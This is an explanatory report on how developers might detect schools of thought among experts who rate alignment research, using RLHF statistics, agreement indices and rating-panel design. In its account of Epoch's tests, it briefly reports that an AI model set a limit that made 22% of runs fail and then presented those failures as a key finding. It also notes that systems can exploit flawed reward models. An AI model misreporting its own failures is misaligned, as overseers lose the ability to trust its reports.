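# Inferring schools of thought among alignment-research raters from their ratings instead of their affiliations

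## Why raters of alignment research are sorted into schools

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Some of it is experimental work on existing models, and some is theoretical argument about models that nobody has built yet. Researchers now give part of this work to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and draft papers that someone then has to judge. A rater is an expert who scores or compares pieces of alignment research. A developer can turn raters' scores into a training reward, so that the AI system learns to produce more of what the raters approve of.

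Raters want different things from a paper. One may look first for an experiment on a real model, another for an argument that would still hold for a far more capable one. Raters who consistently share such a preference form a school, and the reward then depends on how many raters from each school the developer happened to recruit. The developer could identify the schools by asking raters where they work or what they call themselves, or could ignore those labels and infer the schools from the ratings.

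### How ratings become a reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat as a problem in statistics. People see two outputs written for the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives any output *y* for a prompt *x* a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties the numbers to the choices:

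P(first output preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

An output that scores one point above its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points above should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

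A second stage of training adjusts the AI system to raise its average predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the system may learn to exploit its flaws. Liu and colleagues have chatbot answers in mind. For research, the prompt would be a research question and the output a paper.

The formula uses the same *r* for every rater. Suppose seven raters always prefer the first of two papers and five always prefer the second. The best-fitting gap in *r* is ln(7/5), or about 0.34, which is nearly a tie. Twelve unsure raters who each chose the first paper with probability 7/12 would, on average, produce the same gap. Researchers cannot use the reward model to distinguish a divided panel from a hesitant one unless they record which rater made each choice and look for a pattern.

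### Why alignment results need judges

Developers would rather not depend on opinion, and for many tasks they don't have to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts an existing distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, are ones where anyone can verify success and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ on them.

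Researchers who want to make models more capable can train a model, run a benchmark, change something and repeat. Alignment researchers have no equivalent process, because they want to know whether a model will misbehave once people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by releasing it and waiting. They use stand-ins instead, such as tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal states, and experiments on weaker and safer models. How much these results tell us about whether a model will misbehave in use is a matter of judgement, and a rater who approves a paper is partly making that judgement.

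Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt that human approval is reliable enough to use as a reward. They argue that human judgement makes systematic errors on the hardest fuzzy tasks, so approval does not show that a paper is correct, and training on approval makes the remaining errors more likely to be ones that reviewers miss. They add that reviewers share biases, so their verdicts are less independent than they look. Knowing the schools answers only a small part of this serious objection. Approval from two schools that look for different faults is better evidence than the same number of approvals from one school, but reviewers would still miss a mistake that every school shares.

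In 2026, experts graded research by AI systems on a small scale. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far they can be controlled, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model have shifted. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections, although the agents had done all the engineering without help.

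The reviewers objected mostly to problems that no automatic test would have caught, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond what the experiments showed. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automatic judge could allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. They could not establish that they had such a judge, because both papers deserved rejection and a judge that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

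The research group Epoch AI ran a broader test on its own work, which is mostly not alignment research. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the items on which Epoch would assess an employee, and did worse on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Newer models did not change the result in November, when none of six met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

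Neither project can provide evidence about schools. Epoch graded against its own standard. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each reviewer judged an answer to a question they had already answered in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues list this as a possible bias, since reviewers may prefer their own approach.

### Three sources of disagreement

When two raters give the same paper different scores, there are three possible explanations, and a simple sum keeps them apart. Write the score that rater *i* gives paper *j* as

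*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *d*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *q* is the paper's general standing among all the raters. The term *b* is the rater's severity, or tendency to score high or low whatever the paper. The term *d* is how much this rater's standard raises or lowers this paper's score, and *e* is random error from sources such as tiredness, a misread figure, or a random choice between two adjacent scores.

Random error can be large. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement among people who label text for AI training, cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Those annotators were not experts judging research, and alignment raters may be more consistent. Averaging several ratings of the same paper by the same person reduces random error. Random errors should also be uncorrelated between raters.

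Severity does not average away, but subtracting each rater's mean score removes it, at least if all of them rated the same papers. Asking raters to compare papers avoids it altogether, because *b* appears in both scores and cancels. If a harsh rater and a generous one rank ten papers in the same order, they agree about the research but use the scale differently.

Both corrections leave *d*, a lasting difference in standards. Only this difference can form a school, and only if several raters share it. A school is a group of raters who judge research by similar standards and so tend to agree on which work is good. In the notation above, their values of *d* rise and fall together from paper to paper.

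The terms that make up a real rating can be hard to separate, as a study of psychiatrists shows. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a joint session to calibrate their scoring. Agreement was still poor throughout. The raters differed partly in severity, with average scores of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. But the strictest, Rater C, gave the lowest scores on scales such as empathy and the highest on the two scales for potential harm. Adding a constant to C's scores would not have brought them into line with the others, so severity alone cannot explain the disagreement.

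The widest gap was on a scale for whether the chatbot made its own limits clear, where Rater A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was below zero on this scale, meaning agreement was worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues cite this as a sign of structured conflict, but a large constant gap between raters can by itself push alpha below zero. Judging from this scale alone, C could simply be a harsh marker.

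The interviews are better evidence here than the numbers. C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, but they are not two schools, because only one rater held each, and three raters with three outlooks cannot show whether anyone else shares them.

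Peer review in machine learning has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. The subjective half combines error, severity and standards, and it is unknown how much of it comes from schools.

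### Declared affiliations and inferred schools

Raters can be grouped by declared affiliation or by inferred school. A declared affiliation is a label that a rater has before rating anything, such as an employer, a training programme, a field, or a self-description, perhaps picked from an existing list of alignment schools. An inferred school is a group that an analyst finds from the ratings alone, usually with a statistical model that assumes each rater belongs to one of a few hidden classes.

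Declared affiliations are easy to collect and check. Whether they predict a rater's standards has to be tested, and for text annotators the results vary. Xu and Jurgens describe studies in which political attitudes are associated with different judgements of toxic language, and others in which demographic labels explain little. They warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average, and inferring a rater's standards from their employer risks the same mistake.

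Inferring schools from ratings avoids this problem, but it requires many raters, several of whom have scored the same papers, and a record of who gave which score. A search of recent preprints found no public dataset of alignment-research ratings with rater identities, though the search was narrow and one may well exist elsewhere or sit unpublished inside a company. The nearest public release is from Kirgis and colleagues, who published their expert reviews with the reviewers' names. However, only a paper's own authors graded the agent's version of it, so the reviews never show outside experts with different standards judging the same work. Jafari and colleagues released ratings with the right overlap, since all three psychiatrists rated all 360 answers, but the raters are from another profession and too few to form groups. Most of the evidence on how well inference works therefore concerns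 economists, legislators and data annotators, and applies to alignment raters only by analogy.

### The example panel

An invented panel makes the two kinds of grouping easier to compare. It has 12 raters, who approve or reject each of three papers. Seven share a standard called X, and five share a standard called Y. Six work at Lab A and six at Institute B.

| | Standard X | Standard Y |
|---|---|---|
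| Raters at Lab A | 5 | 1 |
| Raters at Institute B | 2 | 4 |
| All raters | 7 | 5 |
| Chance of approving paper P (an experiment) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of approving paper Q (a theoretical argument) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance of approving paper R | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The approval probabilities allow for random error, so even a rater with standard X rejects the experiment one time in ten. The two standards are almost equally severe. Averaged over the three papers, a rater with standard X approves 54% of the time and a rater with standard Y 51%, so an analyst who compared only these averages would conclude that the panel broadly agreed.

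The two groups disagree about Papers P and Q but not about Paper R, so a vote on R doesn't show which standard a rater holds. No rater likes R best, but neither group rejects it as firmly as X rejects Q or Y rejects P, so some formulas for combining the groups' scores would rank it first.

A rater's employer only partly predicts which standard the rater holds. Nine of the 12 raters hold the standard that is more common where they work, while one at Lab A and two at Institute B do not. A developer who ran this panel would know the raters' employers and see their votes, but would have to infer the split into X and Y and the chances of approval that go with it.

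## Sorting raters by what they say or where they work

The simplest way to group raters is by declared affiliation, such as the employer in the example panel. Nobody knows how well employers or other labels would match the standards real alignment raters apply. However, surveys and maps of the field exist, and researchers who study data annotators have developed ways to test a label.

### The available labels

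A developer can ask raters which school they belong to, either in their own words or from a list. It can sort them by employer without asking, since most raters' websites say where they work. It can also ask peers to nominate colleagues who represent a given outlook. A questionnaire about beliefs, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, lets the developer group raters by their answers without naming any school. The developer can also group raters by what they have published.

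These labels are easy to collect, and they exist before the first rating, so the developer can use them to recruit a balanced panel. Raters can also object if they think the developer has put them in the wrong group, which is harder when a statistical model produces the grouping.

But labels are coarse, since one employer can run several research programmes. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview of the field, has separate entries for an academic lab, an agenda called selection theorems and a group of four to six people called Team Shard. Labels also go out of date as people change jobs or views.

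Raters can also give a false label to gain influence for their own standard. Suppose the developer of the example panel asks raters which standard they hold and gives each declared school half of the weight, so that the seven raters with standard X can't outvote the five with standard Y. If one X rater claims to hold Y, each declared school has six members, every vote counts for a twelfth, and the seven X raters have 7/12 of the weight, just as they did before the correction. A rater could also try to mislead a statistical model, but only by approving papers they think are bad or rejecting papers they think are good.

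An employer label also mixes two kinds of favouritism. A rater at Lab A may prefer a paper because it came from Lab A, or because it uses methods that people at Lab A believe in. The sociologists Travis and Collins drew this distinction in 1991, after observing the grant committees of a British research council. They argued that studies of peer review had looked for favouritism within institutions and neglected favouritism within schools of thought, whose members may work at many institutions. A developer can remove most of the institutional favouritism by hiding which lab's AI system wrote a paper, but a preference for the paper's method would remain because raters can still see it.

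### Maps of the field

In *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a widely applicable list of schools that sorts people by how they think about AI risk.

| Cluster | Outlook | Central members |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Catastrophe very likely; work very different from mainstream machine learning | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
| Structural risk | Catastrophe more likely than not, through systemic causes and interactions among many AI systems | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch |
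| Constellation | More optimistic; concerned with AI that seeks power; more conceptual than mainstream machine learning | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky |
| Prosaic | Experiments and larger models; usually sceptical of conceptual arguments | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Mainstream | Closest to mainstream machine learning; typically more worried about misuse than misalignment | Scott Aaronson, David Bau |

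Ngo calls any such division "inherently very lossy" and asks readers not to overemphasise the differences. The list rests on Ngo's impressions, including a gut feeling that the clusters are about the same size. The Constellation cluster is named after a shared workspace, and the MIRI cluster after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A rater who saw these names on a form might choose one based on the organisation rather than the outlook.

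Some of the descriptions suggest how a member would rate a paper. A prosaic researcher would probably give a low score to paper Q, the theoretical argument in the example panel. It is much less clear how someone in the structural risk cluster would rate paper P, the experiment.

A program can also sort researchers' publications. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) did this with preprints and with posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. They used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that similar articles had similar numbers. They then applied k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of compact groups. They chose five groups and named them agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

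Many authors don't fit into one group. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four groups, with 154 articles in alignment foundations, 54 in value alignment, 22 in agent alignment and 9 in AI governance. The groups also don't match the clusters on Ngo's list. Hendrycks and Christiano are in different clusters, but both were among the most prolific authors on tool alignment, so a developer who used this map instead of Ngo's list might put them together.

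The map dates from before ChatGPT and is now mostly of historical interest. A newer collection, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment (2026)*, has 497 papers, of which 206 are technical and 291 are sociotechnical (also dealing with people and institutions). Annotators found no clear alignment target in 69 papers, so it can be hard to tell from a paper even what its authors wanted to align AI with. Updating the map would not solve the main difficulty, which is that a publication record shows what people chose to work on, and they may also value other kinds of work, as when a theorist admires a good experiment.

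### Surveys of alignment researchers

In spring 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents were most excited about model testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), followed by "prosaic" methods such as fine-tuning, plans to have AI systems do the alignment work, and finally theory. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

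An average ranking can't show whether raters belong to different schools of thought, just as a reward model's score doesn't show whether a panel was divided or unsure. AE Studio published the anonymised answers, so an analyst could look for groups in them, but the answers are opinions about research directions, not ratings of papers.

The survey also shows that employer labels are awkward to use. The list of respondents' organisations has 25 entries, from OpenAI and Anthropic to small training programmes, so an even split would put only about five people in each. The list would also need tidying before use, because AI Safety Camp appears twice, once under its initials, and the evaluation organisation METR had recently changed its name from ARC Evals.

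Berg and colleagues asked respondents for their own views and for their guesses about the community's views. Respondents were good at guessing which research directions the community favoured, but they were wrong about some other things. For example, they thought most of their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, when most did not. People who misjudge the field as a whole may also misjudge individuals, which is a reason to be cautious about peer nomination.

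Nomination also makes the results depend heavily on who picks the nominees. CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, put the same statements to a panel of 14 researchers and to users of the Effective Altruism Forum. One statement was that, at the margin, work on the risk of vast suffering is more important than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to 5, the panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2) and the forum users towards disagreeing (−1.2). A commenter objected that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience. CaML accepted that the panel was unusually focused on suffering, so the gap may mostly reflect whom it invited.

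Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and concluded that they "cluster into two viewpoints", but few of the respondents were AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Academics made up 66.3% of the sample, people in industry 16.3% and AI safety researchers 9.3%. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

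The percentages are consistent with 86 people having given their profession, eight of whom worked on safety. Only seven of these eight seem to have rated the statements, because every average score that Field reports for the group is a multiple of one-seventh.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 to 5. Field drew a network linking any two statements whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that humans could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view combines the belief that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation with concern about catastrophe.

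These clusters are made up of beliefs, which can correlate even if the respondents don't form groups. Suppose 111 people were spread evenly from unworried to very worried, and the less worried they were, the more they agreed with the "tool" statements. Those statements would correlate strongly, but no gap would separate one camp from another. Finding camps would require checking whether the respondents themselves cluster, for instance with a latent-class model. The threshold for drawing a line between two statements was also low, since a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

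Field's averages by profession test a label more directly. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On whether a drive for self-preservation will emerge, the averages were much closer, at 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36. But a panel of alignment raters would be mostly safety researchers, and their average can't show how they differ from one another.

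### Comparing agreement within and between groups

If a label tracks a school, raters who share it should agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, express this as a ratio, which they call the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that raters who share a label agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher value means they agree more with each other, and a lower value means they agree more with outsiders, which can happen when a label lumps two opposing camps together.

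Several measures of agreement will work. The simplest is the chance that two raters give a paper the same verdict. In the example panel, two raters with standard X both approve paper P with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. Averaging such figures over all three papers and all pairs of raters gives:

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
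|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 55% | 48% | 1.15 |
| Institute B | 51% | 48% | 1.06 |
| Standard X | 64% | 37% | 1.72 |
| Standard Y | 67% | 37% | 1.81 |

The employer label picks up only a faint trace of the two standards, even though it is right for nine raters out of 12.

An index slightly above 1 could also be due to chance. To test for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the labels among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a more extreme result than the real ones. The example panel would fail this kind of test even if the analyst knew every rater's standard. Of the 924 ways to assign six of the 12 raters to Lab A and the rest to Institute B, 224 (24%) divide the standards at least as unevenly as the real assignment. With 24 raters in the same proportions, the figure falls to 3.6%. An analyst who had only the votes would need even more evidence.

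Prabhakaran and colleagues tried the method on non-expert annotators. In one dataset, 104 raters judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. Age and gender alone made no significant difference, but combinations of race and gender did, with an index of 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women. In another dataset, more than 4,000 people judged how offensive social-media posts were. Region mattered there, with an index of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America. Employer might likewise matter for alignment raters only in combination with something else, such as training in philosophy. But combining traits makes the groups smaller, and each combination adds another test that could come out significant by chance.

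A high index doesn't always indicate a shared standard. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the agreement among White men to their strong tendency to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one. That sounds more like a similar level of severity, which an analyst would want to correct for before looking for schools.

The index is also unreliable when agreement is low. Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly used Krippendorff's alpha within groups and a related measure between them, and all the values were below 0.25. The highest index, 2.2, was for raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries, whose agreement with each other was 0.14. For the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, alpha fell below zero on one scale, and a ratio of negative numbers would be meaningless.

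### Predicting ratings from a label

An analyst can test a label more strictly by checking whether it improves predictions of held-out ratings. The result depends on what else the analyst knows about the rater.

Suppose the example panel is about to rate a new experiment, and that raters with each standard are as likely to approve it as they were to approve paper P. Without further information, the chance that a given rater will approve is 61%. It is 78% if the rater works at Lab A and 43% if they work at Institute B, so knowing the employer helps quite a lot in predicting the rating. But if the rater has already approved two similar experiments and rejected two theoretical arguments like paper Q, the chance is 90% at either employer, because those four votes leave little doubt about which standard the rater holds.

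Something similar happens with real annotators. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 people, about 22 each, on whether online comments were toxic. The researchers started with a model that had a separate component for each person. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

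Neither the real groups nor the random ones made a significant difference to a model that had already learned from each person's own judgements. For men, it scored 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random groups on a 100-point measure of accuracy. *Beyond Demographics (2025)* reports a similar result for large language models. Training them on gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions of individual ratings, but training them on a person's own annotations helped by a relatively large margin.

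Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found labels more useful. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks and chooses two or three for each prediction, based on the text and the rater's identity and demographic profile. On toxicity ratings from the same source Orlikowski and colleagues used, DEM-MoE beat every competing model for every demographic group. It also did especially well on offensive comments and on conversations between doctors and patients.

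The results on toxicity may conflict less than they appear to. Orlikowski and colleagues tested their model on people whose other judgements were in its training data. In the toxicity data of Xu and colleagues, the overlap between the people in the training and test sets was only 40%, and for a new person, a model has only a demographic profile to use. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap was about 90% for the offensive comments and the medical conversations. Xu and colleagues also compared models that differed in more than their use of labels, so the labels' contribution is hard to isolate.

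DEM-MoE did worse on chatbot safety, where demographics had little influence on the ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues had found significant group differences in ratings of the same 350 conversations, so a statistically significant association can evidently be of little use for prediction.

The choice of test also matters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each labelled group has its own correct answer for every item, and that each rater sometimes gives this answer and sometimes a careless one. The model estimates the groups' answers, which Ivey and colleagues then use to train another model. This improved predictions about politeness compared with majority voting and other standard methods, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. DEM-MoE, tested on ratings from the same collection, had shown clearer gains on offensiveness than on politeness. Ivey and colleagues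 measured how well a model reproduced the spread of answers within a group, while Xu and colleagues measured the error in a model's predictions of individual ratings.

Labels may also fail to explain how people use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj estimated each person's offset (how high they generally score) and slope (how far they spread their scores), and pulled uncertain estimates towards the average. This reduced prediction error by 8.6% compared with using one offset and slope for everybody. Of six attributes, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

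This result has limited bearing on schools of thought, because an offset is a form of severity. Raj proves that the correction can't change which of two answers the model ranks higher for a person, as long as that person's slope is positive.

None of these studies involved alignment experts, and most of the labels were demographic. Whether a rater identifies as a theorist probably predicts how they would score a theoretical paper better than their age or gender does. Employers and self-described schools might therefore predict alignment ratings better than demographics predict judgements of toxicity. A developer could test this by repeating Orlikowski and colleagues' comparison, including the control with shuffled labels, using employers and self-described schools as the labels.

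A developer can use labels for new raters and rely on them less as ratings accumulate. An analyst can also include affiliation in a mixture model as a predictor of a rater's school. Ivey and colleagues note that their model could use inferred groups instead of declared ones.

Whether raters are grouped by what they say or where they work, each group needs enough ratings. Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters in two groups that disagreed on a fifth of the items, with 10% of the answers careless. When the smaller group had 45 members, five ratings per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it had 15 members, the same accuracy took more than 15 ratings per item, because a random selection of raters often included too few from the smaller group. They recommend making sure each group rates enough of the items, which is more efficient than just collecting more ratings.

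## Collecting ratings that can reveal schools

Inferring schools requires shared and repeated ratings, not just a large number of them. An analyst can only tell whether two raters agree if both have rated the same papers, and one rating from each doesn't show whether they would still disagree if they rated a paper again. Because a statistical model can't recover information that nobody recorded, the developer has to plan for both kinds of ratings before collecting any.

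### Overlap between raters

Suppose each rater scores *m* papers, picked at random from a pool of *n*. A given paper goes to both of two raters with probability (*m*/*n*)², so the number of papers they share is, on average,

*n* × (*m*/*n*)² = *m*²/*n*

If each rater scores 10 papers chosen at random from 200, two raters share half a paper on average, and about 59% of pairs share none. If each scores 40, the average overlap rises sixteenfold to eight papers, but 40 papers is a lot to ask of an expert.

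When two raters have scored no papers in common, a statistical model can partly compensate by comparing them through a third rater who shares papers with both. But if 12 raters each score 10 papers from a set of 200, they produce only 120 ratings, so most papers have one rating or none.

Having everyone score a common core of papers creates overlap with fewer ratings. If each of the 12 raters spends six ratings on the core and four on papers that nobody else reads, every pair shares six papers. The panel then rates only 54 different papers, compared with about 92 if all the assignments are random.

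The core should include work that raters are likely to disagree about. In the example panel, two raters with standard X agree about paper P 82% of the time, while two raters with different standards agree only 26% of the time. On paper R, any two raters agree 51% of the time, whether or not they share a standard, so including R in the core would waste 12 ratings. The core should also be varied, because the choice of papers partly determines which groups an analyst can find.

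*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with this kind of overlap, although the annotators compared chatbot answers, not research. At least 10 people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers had found that a model's default answers to a prompt are too similar to reveal how people's preferences differ, so they sampled more varied answers. A developer may face the same problem if one AI system writes all the papers and tends to use the same methods.

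Most preference datasets have far fewer ratings per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the example of LM Arena, a site where people choose between chatbot answers. An early dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

### Why a split vote is ambiguous

A pilot round can help a developer find contested papers, but a split vote has several possible causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which of them an analyst can distinguish with different kinds of data. Suppose many anonymous raters each compare two papers once and must pick one. If they split evenly, at least three explanations fit:

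| Explanation | One forced choice each | The same rater chooses twice | "Undecided" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers between the papers | Even split | Answer changes half the time | Even split |
| Half always prefer one paper, half the other | Even split | Answer never changes | Even split |
| Nobody has a preference, so all guess | Even split | Answer changes half the time | All undecided |

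To treat the general case, write +1 for a preference for the first paper, −1 for a preference for the second and 0 for no preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. Three quantities then describe a comparison:

- μ is the average answer across all raters.
- τ is the lasting component of disagreement. Each rater has a personal average, which would emerge if they answered the same question many times, and τ is the variance of these averages across raters.
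- α is the share of answers that would be 0 if raters were free to abstain.

The first paper wins a forced choice with probability (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous forced choices reveal μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% of raters choose the first paper, μ is 0.4. The share of hidden abstentions could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Recruiting more raters would not narrow either range.

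If the guesses are biased, the analyst can't even recover μ. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference and always pick the paper at the top of the form, while the rest split evenly between the two papers. The top paper wins 70% of the votes, although raters with a preference don't favour it. Randomising the order of the papers would remove this bias.

### Repeat ratings and abstentions

Having the same raters repeat a comparison reveals τ, through a simple formula:

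disagreement between raters − disagreement of a rater with themselves = τ/2

The formula follows from coding each answer as +1 or −1. Two answers then differ with probability (1 − the average of their product)/2. The product averages μ² for two different raters and μ² + τ for one rater who answers twice, because the same personal leaning affects both of that rater's answers.

Suppose two raters disagree on a comparison 40% of the time, and a rater who repeats it gives a different answer 15% of the time. The gap is 0.25, so τ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lasting differences between raters account for 25 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, and raters' inconsistency accounts for the other 15.

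The formula also works for votes to approve (+1) or reject (−1) a single paper. The table shows its results for the papers in the example panel, assuming a large pool of raters with the same seven-to-five split between standards X and Y.

| Paper | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (an experiment) | 47.7% | 23.8% | 0.48 |
| Q (a theoretical argument) | 49.5% | 32.0% | 0.35 |
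| R | 48.7% | 48.7% | 0 |

Raters disagree with each other about equally on all three papers. Only the repeat ratings show that the disagreement over R comes from raters being unsure about it, not from a division between them.

Estimates from a small panel are rough. If 12 raters repeat one comparison and about 15% change their answer, that is about two people, and one more change would lower the estimate of τ by 0.17. An analyst would therefore have to pool repeats from several papers. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous answers and up to 64 pairs of repeats for each comparison, far more than a panel of alignment experts is likely to supply.

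The formula also assumes that only a rater's lasting views link their first and second answers, but someone who remembers their first answer may just repeat it. If raters would change 25% of their answers without this memory but change only 15% with it, the estimate of τ is 0.5 when it should be 0.3. Waiting longer between ratings helps, but it also gives raters time to change their minds for good reasons, which biases the estimate of τ downwards. Memory is probably a bigger problem for research papers than for short chatbot answers.

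Repeating a comparison can't reveal hidden abstentions, because guessing and wavering look the same in the ratings. An "undecided" option reveals them directly, since α is the share of raters who choose it. But a single option combines raters who think the papers are equally good with raters who think they can't be compared, as might happen with an experiment and a theoretical argument. Offering "equally good" and "can't be compared" as separate answers solves this. If raters also repeat comparisons with these options available, the analyst can check whether the same people keep abstaining and whether they lean towards one side when they do choose.

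A high τ doesn't prove that schools exist. Saravanan and colleagues point out that raters may consistently disagree because they interpret the task differently. Twelve raters with 12 private standards could also produce a high τ. To find a shared standard, an analyst has to examine how raters' votes on one paper correlate with their votes on others, which requires knowing who cast each vote. In the example panel, a rater has a 23% probability of approving both P and Q, compared with 33% if votes on the two papers were unrelated. Independent random errors can't explain this gap, so it is evidence of lasting differences between raters even if nobody rates a paper twice.

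### Comparing two papers or three

The number of papers in each comparison also matters, at least when each rater makes only one comparison. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) asked when people's choices reveal the mix of preferences in a population. They assume that a rater's reward for an output is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. The weights, β, differ between raters, and the analyst wants to know their distribution.

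Suppose half the raters have weights β, the other half have weights −β, and each rater compares only one pair of outputs. If a rater with weights β picks the first output with probability σ(*z*), a rater with weights −β picks it with probability 1 − σ(*z*). The average probability across raters is one half for every pair, whatever β is, so the data can't be used to tell strongly opposed raters from indifferent ones.

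The same thing happens when the sides are uneven. If seven raters have one set of weights and five have the opposite, the first output wins with probability (5 + 2σ(*z*))/12. Two raters with the first set of weights and ten indifferent raters give the same probability. An analyst could therefore mistake two opposed schools for a mostly indifferent group in which a few raters have a preference.

Adding a third option distinguishes indifferent raters from raters split between two opposing preferences. Suppose raters pick their favourite from an experimental paper, a theoretical paper and a mixture of the two, which score +1, −1 and 0 on a single feature. Indifferent raters choose the mixed paper a third of the time. If half the raters give the feature a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2, they choose the mixed paper only 12% of the time, because most of them prefer one of the extremes.

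Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem that the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari published in 2012. With infinitely many raters, one favourite from each determines the whole distribution of weights if:

- each choice has at least three options
- the features of every option vary freely over a range that includes zero
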